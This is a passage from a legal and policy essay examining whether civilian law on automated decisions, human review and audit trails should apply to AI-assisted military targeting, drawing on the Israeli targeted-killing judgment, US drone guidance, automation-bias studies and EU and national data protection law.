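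The court classed the targets as civilians, so the army could attack them only if they were taking a direct part in hostilities, but it interpreted direct participation broadly. It included planning attacks, sending others to carry them out and driving ammunition to the place where fighters will use it, but not selling the fighters food or medicine, giving them money or spreading their propaganda. Someone who took part once and then broke with the group regains protection, but an active member who is resting between attacks does not.

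This broad reading raised the risk that the army would kill peaceful civilians, so, as Murphy and Radsan explain, the court attached conditions:

- **Verification.** Before attacking, the army must thoroughly verify the person's identity and activity. The burden of proof is on the army, and it is a heavy one.
- **Less harmful means.** The army may not kill someone whom it could arrest without too great a risk to its forces or others.
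- **Investigation.** After an attack on a civilian, an independent inquiry within the executive examines how precise the identification was and the circumstances of the attack. The state should compensate innocent victims in appropriate cases.
- **Proportionality.** The usual limit on harm to bystanders still applies.

The judges did not discuss software, but two of these conditions apply directly to it. An army must verify a person's activity as well as their identity, so a high score for resemblance to known militants would not be enough. An investigator who has to judge the precision of an identification would also need to see the score, the evidence on the analyst's screen and what the analyst did with it. An army could not comply without keeping such a record, so the judgment already implies something like Citron's audit trail.

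The Israeli court drew on the European Court of Human Rights to define what makes an inquiry independent. In *McKerr v. United Kingdom* (2001), a case about three suspected IRA members whom police had shot, the European court required the state to start an investigation promptly and on its own initiative. The investigators had to be independent of those involved and able to determine whether the force was justified, and the investigation had to be open to enough public scrutiny to secure accountability "in practice as well as in theory".

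Israel's best-known investigation reported eight and a half years after the strike it examined. In July 2002 the Israeli air force dropped a one-ton bomb on the house of Salah Shehadeh, who led Hamas's military wing, killing him and at least 13 civilians. The government appointed a commission in 2008. In February 2011 the commission reported that the harm had been disproportionate but that faulty intelligence had kept the planners from foreseeing it, and it recommended no prosecutions. The commission identified what had gone wrong, but a program that produces new nominations every day needs to be corrected much sooner.

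It is also uncertain how much of the judgment applies to the war in Gaza. The court's conditions protect civilians who take part in hostilities, while the IDF treats members of Hamas's military wing as lawful targets by status. The IDF could therefore argue that it need not consider arresting them or investigate each of their deaths, but it would still have to verify that they were members.

### Kill lists and the 2013 guidance

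The United States developed elaborate targeting procedures without being ordered to by a court. Gregory McNeal, a law professor, describes them in Lawfare's *Kill-List Baseball Cards and the Targeting Paper Trail*. Analysts open an electronic folder on each possible target, containing intercepts, informants' reports, images, a diagram of the person's contacts and notes on gaps in the intelligence. The folder also records who approved the target at each step. Staff who did not collect the information review it. Several agencies then comment on the target's identity, the legal position and the likely harm to civilians, and officials check that a strike would serve national policy. Finally, senior officials vote on the target, and can concur, concur with comment, not concur or abstain.

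The President or another approving official sees the folder condensed to a "baseball card", a single slide with a photograph, a short biography and the main evidence. According to Lawfare, these officials rely on the earlier checks to have removed doubtful names. They can ask for more information, but might not. McNeal recognizes that dozens of participants can catch more mistakes, but also that each can later claim to have relied on somebody else.

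Software could make that worse. Suppose a program's score helps to put a man in a folder, an analyst summarises the folder, and six officials approve the summary. The record would show that seven people took part in the decision, even if none of them had checked whether he was a fighter. An audit trail therefore needs to record who signed, which documents each person opened, and what they concluded from them.

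President Obama's Presidential Policy Guidance of 22 May 2013 set rules for strikes outside areas of active hostilities. Officials needed "near certainty" that the target was present and that the strike would not injure or kill non-combatants. They also had to conclude that capture was not feasible. An agency nominated the target, lawyers reviewed the nomination, and senior officials from several departments considered it. The President made the decision if they disagreed or if the target was an American. After a strike, the agency that carried it out reported the results.

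This was administrative law in most respects except enforcement. It had a fixed procedure, a written record and criteria that were published at least in summary. Like the Israeli judgment, it required careful identification and a preference for capture. But the agency reported on its own strike, and no court could review the findings. The public saw the full procedure, with redactions, only in 2016, after the American Civil Liberties Union had sued for it. A president could rewrite the procedure at will. Donald Trump replaced it with looser rules in 2017, Joe Biden tightened them in 2022, and Trump reportedly loosened them again in 2025. An Israeli government would have had to persuade its parliament or the court to change the 2006 conditions.

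### Nobody to argue the other side

Courts find mistakes partly because someone in the case wants to expose them. Colorado's benefits system is an awkward example for anyone who would do without the individual right, because lawsuits helped force the state to find and fix the faulty rules. Residents had brought a class action, and the federal government had sued over food stamps paid in error. People whom an army has killed cannot sue, and those who believed they were on a target list have had little success in court. *Bouncing the Executive's Blank Check* (2013) objects that the American executive makes the whole decision to target a citizen alone and has disclosed little about its procedures or criteria.

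One reply is that an army could assign an officer, with access to the whole file and no stake in the number of strikes, to argue that each nominated person is a civilian. Murphy and Radsan suggest adding a special national security court, modelled on the one that supervises foreign intelligence surveillance. They also acknowledge doubts about the inspector general's independence. Vice President Dick Cheney reportedly tried to influence the CIA's inspector general after a critical 2004 report on the treatment of detainees. An officer whose promotion depended on the targeting commander would be in a much weaker position than the inspector general.

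Internal review can still be useful without an opponent. The European staff who check airline passengers rejected at least five out of every six software matches, with no passenger or lawyer pressing them. They had little reason to want many matches, whereas a targeting unit ordered to produce more targets has a reason to want many. Whether internal review works may depend more on what the reviewers' superiors reward than on whether anyone argues on the target's behalf.

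### Checking what nobody may see

Secrecy is a more practical obstacle. Brooks (2015) notes that in court filings the US government would neither confirm nor deny its part in drone strikes outside traditional battlefields, although the strikes were widely known. Adding AI creates what Ashley Deeks, a law professor who has worked on national security in government, calls a "double black box" in a 2025 book of that name. The public cannot see what the security agencies do, and the agencies may not understand how their own software reaches its results.

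An army can keep an audit trail secret from the public and still let investigators with security clearances read it. Deeks argued in *Secret Reason-Giving* (2020) that officials who must justify a decision to one another may decide better even if their reasons stay classified. That seems plausible as long as whoever reads the reasons can reject bad ones. If analysts paste the same sentence into every file and nobody objects, the review is still a formality despite the requirement to give reasons.

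Citron made similar allowances for the "No Fly" list, which keeps suspected terrorists off aircraft. National security might justify withholding advance notice from people on the list and keeping the program's source code secret, but an independent board could still test the system, using data that included its false matches. A government audit found that more than half of the tens of thousands of matches referred for checking between 2003 and January 2006 were misidentifications. The auditors could publish that figure without revealing who was on the list. An army could do the same with its override rate. A high rate might encourage the enemy to feed the software false data, but a figure published some months late would reveal little.

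### Four hundred targets a day

The Israeli court designed its conditions for a fairly small programme. According to the judgment, by the end of 2005 such strikes had killed nearly 300 members of armed organisations and some 150 nearby civilians in about five years. Early in the Gaza war, the military reportedly attacked more than 400 targets a day, including buildings. If each strike required 40 hours of investigation, that rate would require 2,000 investigators working eight hours a day. The American procedure, with its folders and interagency votes, would be even harder to sustain at that pace.

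Citron proposes that civilian agencies with a high volume of cases look for errors in the program. Under the *Mathews* test, courts traditionally compare the cost of a procedure with its benefit in cases like the one before them. Bringing in an expert to examine a benefits program looks far too expensive when only one child's medical cover is at stake. The same cost is reasonable if the expert finds a fault that affects thousands of other people, and Citron would have courts count those later benefits too.

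An army could apply this by auditing a random sample. Suppose auditors take 400 of a program's nominations and spend five hours on each, which is a week's work for 50 people. If 40 are wrong, the error rate for all the nominations is probably between about 7 and 13 percent. The auditors could also check whether the people wrongly nominated fell into particular groups, such as civil defence workers or men who had inherited a relative's phone. The estimate would be only as accurate as the auditors' judgments of who was a fighter, so they would need sources the program had not used and would have to report unresolved cases separately.

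A sample cannot replace verification of each target, which IHL requires. But a commander can use it to judge how much to trust a nomination, and the results can give the army grounds to withdraw the program. For that, someone would have to decide beforehand what error rate is too high. Neither the Israeli judgment nor the 2013 guidance sets such a limit.

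## The case that human review is the wrong safeguard to copy

Some scholars argue that even reviewers who meet the civil test miss many mistakes when they check a machine's recommendations one at a time, and that requiring review makes it easier for governments to use bad software. They would rely mainly on checks such as audits. By auditing a sample of its nominations, an army can learn how often the software is wrong without having to trust the analysts who approved the nominations.

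Automation bias means relying on a machine more than its reliability justifies. Someone who follows wrong advice, such as by approving a civilian whom the software has nominated as a target, makes an error of commission. Someone who overlooks a problem because the software gave no warning, such as a family that has moved into the target's house, makes an error of omission. People also reject good advice, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, give the example of the American warship USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting the combat system's correct identification of it as civilian. Selective adherence means following a machine's advice when it fits a stereotype or an existing opinion, and resisting it otherwise.

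### Reviewers with every advantage

Ben Green surveyed 41 policies on government algorithms for *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. Only seven called for "meaningful" human involvement, and none defined the word precisely. Together, the seven suggested that reviewers must be able to overrule the algorithm, understand how it works and weigh all the relevant information. Under the European guidelines in WP251, reviewers should have much the same authority and information. Green argues that the evidence gives little support to any of these requirements.

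American judges are free to override scores that predict whether a defendant will offend again. In several jurisdictions they often do, but mostly to detain people whose scores favored release, and they tend to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Helping reviewers understand a recommendation doesn't reliably improve their decisions either. In some experiments, explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more. Reviewers also may not weigh all the information, because automation bias persists despite training and explicit instructions to verify, and people give extra weight to whatever factor an algorithm highlights, often without noticing. Police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they actually were.

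The evidence about judges applies only partly to targeting. A judge can make the outcome harsher than the score suggests, but an analyst who just reviews nominations can only remove names. Wrongly removing a name may spare a fighter who later kills someone, but it cannot put a civilian on the list.

Green also objects that human review makes flawed systems seem legitimate, and this objection is stronger for targeting. Suppose a commander would accept a cut-off score of 90 without human review, which produces 1,000 nominations, 50 of them civilians. Because analysts will now review every name, the commander lowers the cut-off to 80, which produces 2,000 nominations, 200 of them civilians. If the analysts catch a quarter of the mistakes, they remove 50 civilians and leave 150, three times as many as on the list the commander would have accepted without review.

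Courts can make the same mistake. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk score in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the lower court would have imposed it anyway. Green points out that a score is useful only if it is allowed to change sentences, in which case it needs to be good enough to do so. The IDF's rule that its tools are never the sole basis for a target has a similar problem, because an army buys such software expecting to attack different targets, or more of them.

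### Experiments on officials and professionals

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc gave people in the Netherlands a prediction about teachers' performance that other evidence contradicted. In experiments with 605 and 904 participants, they found no automation bias, meaning that people followed an algorithm no more readily than a human expert, though people might still defer too much to both. In the second experiment, participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. The researchers did not find this selective adherence in a third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants. They suggested that the Dutch childcare benefits scandal had recently made officials more alert to discrimination.

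Dutch police officers showed a related habit when they used a realistic mock system for predicting crime. According to *‘Just like I thought’*, they trusted and followed recommendations that agreed with their professional intuition, and explaining the recommendations did not affect their trust. Such officers would reject some bad advice but would be poor at catching a mistake they shared with the machine. An analyst who already believes the men of a certain district are militants has the same weakness.

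In an experiment run by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The professionals made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a program that discriminated or one designed to be fair. They followed the advice in 55 percent of cases, whether or not it was biased. The fair program reduced bias by gender but not by nationality. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025), which published the findings, concluded that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

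These professionals often rejected the AI's advice. An earlier account by EU Policy Lab (2024) says they "largely ignored AI advice", and if each choice was between two candidates, their 55 percent agreement with it is barely better than chance. They failed as a safeguard because their own preferences also discriminated. In interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and an analyst in a unit under pressure to produce targets might likewise put the unit's interests first. If the Israeli army published the same override rate, 45 percent, it would refute the charge that analysts approved everything, but it would not show that they had rejected the right people.

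Review did help in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff use a risk score to decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examines a period when the tool displayed some wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though overruling the tool could require a supervisor's approval. They had other information about each family, so they could notice when a score made no sense.

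Michigan used software to accuse people of unemployment benefit fraud. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price 2023) cites an audit that found 93 percent of the accusations wrong when no human was involved, and 44 percent wrong when a human reviewed them. The reviewers may not account for the whole improvement, because the cases they reviewed may have differed from the others. Even if they do, a 44 percent error rate would be indefensible in a target list.

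The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that automation bias persists with new AI tools, and that its size seems to vary with the task, the interface and whether users are accountable for the result. A percentage measured in a bank therefore cannot be assumed to hold in a targeting unit. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* reviews research which finds that complex tasks and time pressure may increase reliance on a machine, while having to answer to others reduces it. Targeting analysts do complex work quickly and in secret, so the conditions they work in look unfavourable.

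More accurate software may make reviewers worse at catching its mistakes. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found people made significantly more errors of this kind when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An analyst who handles 40 nominations a day from a program that is wrong once in 200 will see about one mistake every five days. It is hard to stay suspicious through the other 199 files when the program is almost always right. Total errors may still fall, but human review will account for less of the improvement.

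### Cadets at West Point

Some evidence suggests that military training reduces automation bias. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, on a hypothetical target identification task. Each cadet identified a target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change the answer. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the nine-country survey in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). The cadets were less prone to automation bias than the civilians, and their trust in the algorithm was better calibrated.

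This result counts against any claim that soldiers inevitably defer to machines. It may reflect what West Point teaches cadets about AI and decisions in combat, but it may also reflect how West Point selects them, or differences between countries, since the civilians came from several. Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove that training made the difference. Fewer than half of the 529 cadets they invited completed the survey, so the most interested cadets may be overrepresented.

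The design may also have made the cadets look better than working analysts would. They had to commit to an answer before they saw any advice, which Green lists as one of the few measures that seem to improve how people use algorithms. An analyst who opens a nomination sees the machine's answer first. The experiment measured only errors of commission, so it cannot show whether cadets would notice a danger that the software had failed to flag. The survey also took a median of only 12 minutes, and it did not test cadets who were on their 300th file of the week, had a superior demanding more targets, or had friends whom the enemy had just killed.

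None of the other experiments tested people selecting targets in a war. Armies' logs of what analysts opened and what they rejected contain the data that would settle the matter, though interpreting a high approval rate would still require an independent check of who the targets were.

### Nine jobs for one person

Crootof and colleagues argue that lawmakers often add a human without deciding what the person is for. They list nine possible purposes: correcting mistakes, stopping a malfunctioning system, giving reasons, respecting the dignity of those affected, taking responsibility, showing that something has been done, slowing the process down, preserving a job, and connecting users with the machine. The purpose determines what the person needs. Someone who corrects mistakes must be able to change the result, while someone who gives reasons only has to understand it. Someone who is there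 only to take the blame can be powerless.

People argue past each other about targeting partly because they want human review for different reasons. Proof that analysts never improved a decision would leave the dignity argument for human control intact, but a commander who expects analysts to correct mistakes would then have no reason to keep them. Using review to slow the process conflicts with the reason for buying the software. Kahn and colleagues report that with the Maven system, 20 American personnel matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 support staff in the Iraq war. An army that wants to reduce its staff this way will not want those who remain to slow the process much.

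Lawmakers often see that an algorithm is inflexible, add a flexible human and expect to get the strengths of both. Crootof and colleagues call this error the "MABA-MABA trap", after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". The combination may instead have new faults. In August 2017 the American destroyer USS John McCain collided with another vessel, and ten sailors died. The destroyer's captain had switched an error-prone navigation system to manual mode, unaware that this removed safeguards. The screen showed which station was in control of the steering, but the type was so small that neither helmsman noticed it was the wrong station. The Navy blamed the captain and initially charged him with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to a modified version of the same system.

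*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names the captain's position after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a human operator who takes the blame for a system's failure despite having had little control over it, and so protects the technology and the people who chose it. Elish's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought too much water was flowing, but the control room gave them no direct reading of a crucial water level. Managers had also ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe. Early news reports mostly blamed human error.

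An analyst with 20 seconds per name would fit Elish's description well. After a mistaken strike, the army could discipline the analyst, while the officers who chose the software, the cut-off and the pace left them unchanged. Kahn and colleagues think that the early reports of checks lasting seconds were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that commanders had accepted. If they are right, the argument about how long analysts spent on each name has drawn attention away from the commanders' more important decision about what level of confidence to accept.

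### What the sceptics would copy instead

Green proposes to stop treating human review as the reason a system is safe, and to require the institution to justify the system before anyone uses it. He does not propose letting the algorithm run without a human, and IHL would not allow an army to do that if human verification was feasible.

Green would forbid some uses however well people reviewed them, such as facial recognition by police and predictive policing. The CJEU's objection to self-learning systems for screening passengers is a similar civil rule. For other uses, Green considers how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm has proved to be. If the decision needs much discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, Green would have humans decide without it. Judging proportionality clearly needs discretion, but identifying a member of an armed group looks more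 like a prediction, so a well-tested algorithm might have a role there.

Proof that a system works would have to cover the people who use it as well as the program. Green proposes that agencies test how laypeople use an algorithm, then how practitioners use it, and adopt it only if the results show that it improves decisions and that staff can do the checking expected of them. Walter (2023) would likewise use human overseers only where they have proved effective for the case in question. Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine argue that the EU's AI Act should have made tests of human oversight compulsory. In their own experiment, people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. An army could run such a test by mixing files on known civilians into the day's target nominations and counting how many its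 analysts reject.

Crootof and colleagues would also regulate reviewers' working conditions. American rules for automatic train control require designers to allow for an operator's imperfect memory and limited ability to process information. They also require the operator to stay actively involved for at least 30 minutes at a time, to keep attention from lapsing. A comparable military rule might cap the number of nominations per analyst or hide the score until the analyst has formed a provisional view.

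Green's scheme would shift responsibility from staff to leaders. The agency must publish its justification, and the public or an elected body must approve it before the system goes into use. Leaders who adopt a flawed algorithm without evidence that staff can oversee it could not then blame the staff. For an army, a parliamentary committee with security clearance could take the public's place. An army may find the demand for proof harder to meet, as it would Citron's tests, because it often never learns who was really a fighter. In that case, taking Green's standard seriously would keep the program out of these decisions altogether, a much stricter result than the token-involvement rule would produce.

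### Whether the civil test already contains the criticism

Defenders of the civil test can reply that most of the bad review the sceptics describe would fail it. Uber lost its appeal in Amsterdam because its review was of that kind. They can treat the experiments as evidence to use in applying the rule, not as a reason to abandon it. Lazcoz and de Hert concede that human intervention is no panacea and will not work without further governance.

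This reply deals well with token approval, but Green's harder cases involve reviewers whose review would count as meaningful. The professionals in the Commission's experiment had relevant experience and often overruled the software, yet discrimination continued. WP251 does require competence, but Levitina, in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, points out that the GDPR itself sets no quality requirements for human decision-making. Levitina proposes assessing reviewers' qualifications and performance continuously. As things stand, once review counts as meaningful, Article 22 no longer applies, however often the software is wrong.

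Regulators could close much of that gap by counting a review as meaningful only if tests show that reviewers catch a substantial share of the system's mistakes. This would go further than current civilian law, but in the same direction. It would not answer Green's objection to systems that are unjust even when accurate, because effective review makes those systems harder to oppose. An army could prove that its analysts caught nearly every error and still face the objection that it should not be scoring a whole population for possible attack.

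## Whether data protection and AI law reach armed forces at all

European law on automated decisions mostly does not apply to armed forces, though the reasons differ between laws. EU legislators left national security out of the GDPR because the EU's treaties reserve it to the member states. National parliaments face no such limit, and those of Britain, the Netherlands and Germany have put their armed forces under data protection law, with exceptions for defence. Private companies that supply armies can still fall under EU law, since a customer's military purpose does not automatically exempt them.

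### Three EU laws

The GDPR, officially *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), does not mention armed forces in its article on scope. Article 2(2) excludes processing "in the course of an activity which falls outside the scope of Union law", as well as processing by member states under the EU's common foreign and security policy, which includes its defence policy. Recital 16, reproduced in GDPR.eu's *Recital 16 Not applicable to activities regarding national and common security*, gives national security as an example of an activity outside EU law. Article 2(2) and the recital both rest on Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, under which national security "remains the sole responsibility of each Member State".

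A national army choosing whom to attack is outside the GDPR, but EU law does cover some of what armies do. In 2021 the CJEU ruled on a Slovenian non-commissioned officer's claim for extra pay for guard duty. It held that EU working-time rules can apply to soldiers, though not during actual military operations. By the same reasoning, an army that used software to reject civilian job applicants might have trouble invoking national security.

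A separate law, the Law Enforcement Directive of 2016, covers the police. Article 11 prohibits solely automated decisions that have an "adverse legal effect" on someone or significantly affect them, unless a law authorises the decision and gives the person at least a right to human intervention. The directive has the same exclusion for activities outside EU law, but it can still apply to a military force doing police work, as when the Dutch Royal Marechaussee investigates crimes at the border. It therefore covers an armed police raid on a suspect's flat but not an air strike on a suspected militant's house.

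Article 2(3) of the AI Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, expressly excludes AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion applies regardless of the type of entity involved, so it covers private manufacturers as well as ministries. A system sold for both military and police use is not exclusively military, so under recital 24 it falls within the Act. Its provider must comply, but the army may use it without following the Act. If police later adopt a program built only for soldiers, the Act applies to the police use.

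### The Council of Europe's two treaties

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has treated defence in opposite ways in two treaties. Article 3(4) of its 2024 convention on AI excludes defence entirely: "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention." The exemption for national security in Article 3(2) is more limited. A state need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security, on the understanding that these activities respect international law, including human rights, and democratic institutions.

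The AI convention is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, including at least three by members of the Council of Europe. In late October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories, including Israel, the United States and the United Kingdom, but only the EU had ratified. The EU declared that it will apply the convention to private companies by implementing the AI Act. The convention would probably create no new duties for a company whose product is exclusively military, because the AI Act excludes such products.

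The other treaty is the Council of Europe's *Convention 108+* (2018), a modernised version of a 1981 data protection convention. Each state must apply it to processing within its jurisdiction "in the public and private sectors", with no exclusion for defence. Article 9 gives everyone a right not to face a significant, solely automated decision "without having his or her views taken into consideration". As in the GDPR, a law can authorise such decisions if it provides suitable safeguards. But unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, the basic right guarantees only that the person's views are considered, not that a human decides.

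An army could not let a suspected fighter comment before a strike, so it would need an exception. Article 11 of Convention 108+ allows exceptions for defence that are provided for by law, respect the essence of fundamental rights, and are "necessary and proportionate" in a democratic society. Under the original convention, a state can declare that it will not apply the treaty to certain kinds of files. According to the Council of Europe's *Guidelines on the general principles of Article 11* (2025), states lose that option once Convention 108+ is in force.

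The guidelines, which are interpretative and not binding, also list duties that no exception can remove. An army lawfully exempt from the rule on automated decisions would still need a legal basis for processing data and would have to keep the processing proportionate. It would have to examine the likely impact on people's rights before scoring began, and add safeguards for sensitive data, particularly against discrimination. Anyone whose rights it violated would need access to a remedy. These duties are close to what supporters of the administrative-law approach want. The law creating an exception must be public and sufficiently detailed, but a state need not publish every safeguard for a covert operation.

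Supervision is the weak point of Article 11 of Convention 108+, because a state may withdraw its data protection authority's power to investigate defence processing. Article 11(3) still requires some form of "independent and effective review and supervision", but a parliament could satisfy the letter of the article with a short defence exception and a supervisor who rarely carried out inspections. Thorsten Wetzling and Charlotte Dietrich examined these provisions in GUARDINT's *Report on the need for a guidance note on Article 11* (2021). They describe the convention as the only binding data protection agreement that extends to national security and defence, but in the text published by the Council of Europe (2021) they also call some of its exceptions "remarkably broad".

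This treaty is not in force either. It needs 38 ratifications to enter into force, and Moldova became the 34th state to ratify it on 15 May 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *Republic of Moldova Becomes the 34th State to Ratify the Convention 108+* (2026). In late November the Dutch Treaty Database's *Protocol amending the Convention for the Protection of Individuals* showed no later ratification. The 1981 convention remains in force but has no rule on automated decisions. Israel and the United States are not parties to either version.

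### British, Dutch and German forces

In its 2026 report on autonomous weapons, Privacy International argues that defence exclusions leave the processing of personal data for such weapons in a "regulatory vacuum". That is a fair description of EU law on the armies themselves. It is less accurate for some national laws, because national parliaments can extend the GDPR's rules to activities that the EU cannot regulate.

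Britain's version of the GDPR covers activities that were outside EU law before Brexit, including defence. But section 26 of the Data Protection Act 2018 exempts personal data from many of the rules where the exemption is "required" for defence purposes or to safeguard national security. The defence ministry can use this exemption to set aside rights on automated decisions, though it must still process data lawfully and assess the impact of high-risk processing. For national security, a minister can sign a certificate that counts as conclusive evidence that the exemption was required. The Act provides no such certificate for defence purposes, so the ministry might have to persuade the regulator or a court that the exemption was required.

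Part 4 of the same Act covers the intelligence services MI5, MI6 and GCHQ. As enacted, section 96 forbids them to take a decision based solely on automated processing if it significantly affects someone, unless the law requires or authorises the decision, or consent or a contract covers it. The services can claim a national security exemption from this too. Parliament still made the rule the starting point for secret work against dangerous people, and let the services justify departures from it. Military intelligence staff in the defence ministry come under section 26 instead.

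The Dutch law implementing the GDPR extends its rules to activities outside EU law and to the armed forces. The defence minister can disapply them when the forces deploy, but must notify the data protection authority as soon as possible. A separate 2017 statute governs the intelligence services, including the military one, and forbids them from taking measures against a person based solely on the results of automated data analysis. This ban closely resembles Article 22 of the GDPR, but it concerns measures by the services themselves and may not cover a commander who acts on their information.

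Dutch data protection law has also affected the army in practice. In 2020 the newspaper NRC revealed that an army unit, the Land Information Manoeuvre Centre, had been gathering information online about people in the Netherlands during the pandemic. The minister stopped the work, and an independent commission concluded in 2023 that it had lacked a legal basis. This was monitoring at home in peacetime, so it is poor evidence of how the law would work during a deployment.

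Germany's Federal Data Protection Act, as written, goes furthest in covering armed forces. Section 1(8) applies the GDPR "accordingly" to public bodies whose activities fall outside EU law, unless this or another statute provides otherwise. Section 85's special rules for defence allow transfers of data abroad for compelling defence reasons, relax some duties to inform people, and let the defence ministry limit the federal commissioner's access in individual cases where that access would endanger national security. None of these rules excludes Article 22. A German unit that used software to nominate people for attack would therefore be subject to the civilian rule by default, unless another statute provided otherwise. No court appears to have tested that reading in a case about a military operation, and a judge might well interpret "accordingly" to leave room for the law of war.

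| Country | Starting point for the armed forces | Main way out |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | UK GDPR applies | Exemption where defence purposes require it, including from the rules on automated decisions |
| Netherlands | GDPR rules apply under the implementing act | The defence minister disapplies them for a deployment and notifies the regulator |
| Germany | GDPR applies "accordingly" under the federal act | Special defence rules, or another statute that departs from the GDPR |

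### Telecoms companies and national security

The CJEU has also resisted governments' attempts to use national security to exempt private companies from EU law. It decided two such cases on 6 October 2020. *Privacy International* concerned a British law that let a minister order telecoms companies to hand bulk records of calls and locations to the intelligence agencies. *La Quadrature du Net* concerned French rules that made companies retain such records for everyone. The Court rejected the governments' argument that Article 4(2) kept both laws outside EU law.

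The court disagreed because the laws required private companies to process data. According to eucrim, it distinguished such processing from activities characteristic of the state and held that a national security purpose alone could not make EU law inapplicable. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Press Release No 123/20* (2020) explains that EU law therefore ruled out general and indiscriminate transfer or retention of these records, although a government facing a serious threat to national security could order some measures. If a state intercepts communications itself, without imposing duties on a provider, these judgments leave the matter mainly to national law.

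*La Quadrature du Net* also dealt with a French law that could require providers to scan everyone's traffic and location data automatically for patterns that suggested a terrorist threat. The court allowed this only during a serious threat that was present or foreseeable, with review by a court or an independent body. The criteria had to be specific, reliable and non-discriminatory. Because such analysis always produces some errors, a person had to re-examine each positive result individually before the authorities took any measure against someone. The court required this human review in national security work two years before its ruling on airline passengers, but only because private companies did the scanning.

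In *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Verfassungsblog, 2024), Plixavra Vogiatzoglou concludes from the 2020 judgments that EU data protection law applies to national security work whenever private companies originally collected the data. That would cover much of modern intelligence, since armies buy or seize phone records and social media posts. But the judgments concerned the companies' obligations. They do not establish that the GDPR still applies to the records once they are in an army's own database, where the army alone decides how to use them.

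Vogiatzoglou also argues that the AI Act's exclusion conflicts with these judgments because the exclusion covers private as well as public bodies. The objection seems overstated. The court was interpreting laws that already applied to telecoms companies, and EU legislators are generally free to regulate less than the treaties allow. The judgments do show that Article 4(2) did not compel legislators to leave every private supplier out of the AI Act. The Act also leaves the GDPR intact, so the GDPR can still apply to a company that the Act excludes.

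### One supplier with two customers

Suppose a company established in the EU collects phone locations, social media posts and commercial records, then uses them to score how likely each person is to belong to a violent group. It sells the scores to a police force, which uses them to choose suspects, and to an army, which uses them to nominate targets.

A company that decides what data to collect and how to score it is a controller under the GDPR, and the 2020 judgments make it hard to argue that selling to an army changes that. Under Article 3, the GDPR applies to the activities of a company's EU establishment wherever the people concerned live, including in a distant war zone. This contradicts Vogiatzoglou's suggestion that processing data about people outside the EU falls outside EU data protection law. The GDPR would not apply to an American supplier that has no EU establishment and scores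 people outside the EU.

If the army drew strongly on the scores, a court could extend the reasoning in SCHUFA and treat the company's scoring as an automated decision. A government could legislate to prevent this, because Article 23 of the GDPR lets member states restrict the rights in Article 22 to protect national security or defence, provided that the restriction respects the essence of fundamental rights and is necessary and proportionate. This power would make little sense if the GDPR never applied to processing for military purposes.

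The position is less clear if the army hires the company to run the program on army servers, with army data and on the army's instructions. The company's staff would be doing something close to the state's own work. The telecoms companies in the 2020 cases held the records as part of their ordinary business, so those cases do not settle the status of such a contractor.

The police customer has to follow Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive, and the AI Act also applies to its use of the product. The Act already bans systems that rely only on profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. If the company's product falls outside that ban, it is likely to count as high-risk. The duties for high-risk systems, including human oversight, apply from 2 December 2027, according to *AI governance for defense across military, dual-use and civilian AI*, a guide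 by the compliance vendor Modulos.

| Activity | Data protection law | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| The company scores people from its own database | GDPR applies to the company | Applies if it offers the system for police as well as military use |
| The police act on the scores | Law Enforcement Directive applies | Applies |
| The army acts on the scores | National law only | Does not apply |
| The company runs a military-only version on the army's instructions | Unsettled under EU law | Does not apply |

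Vogiatzoglou expects a company with civilian and military customers to need at least two systems, one that complies with the AI Act and one that does not. Recital 24 suggests that the company could sell one compliant system to both. The army would then receive a product with logs and controls for human oversight, but the Act would not oblige anyone in the army to use them. A supplier that found compliance expensive could instead make a separate military version and choose which safeguards to include.

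In counterterrorism, it is also hard to separate national security customers from public security customers. The CJEU treats preventing terrorism that could seriously destabilise a country as national security, and fighting ordinary serious crime as public security. A police unit and an intelligence service may be looking at the same suspects, and a company selling to them has to classify its product before anyone knows how serious the threat will be.

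### What the exclusions imply

Opponents of applying the civil rule to targeting can point out that legislators declined several chances to include armed forces. They can read the exclusions as a deliberate judgment that rules for banks and welfare offices do not suit war.

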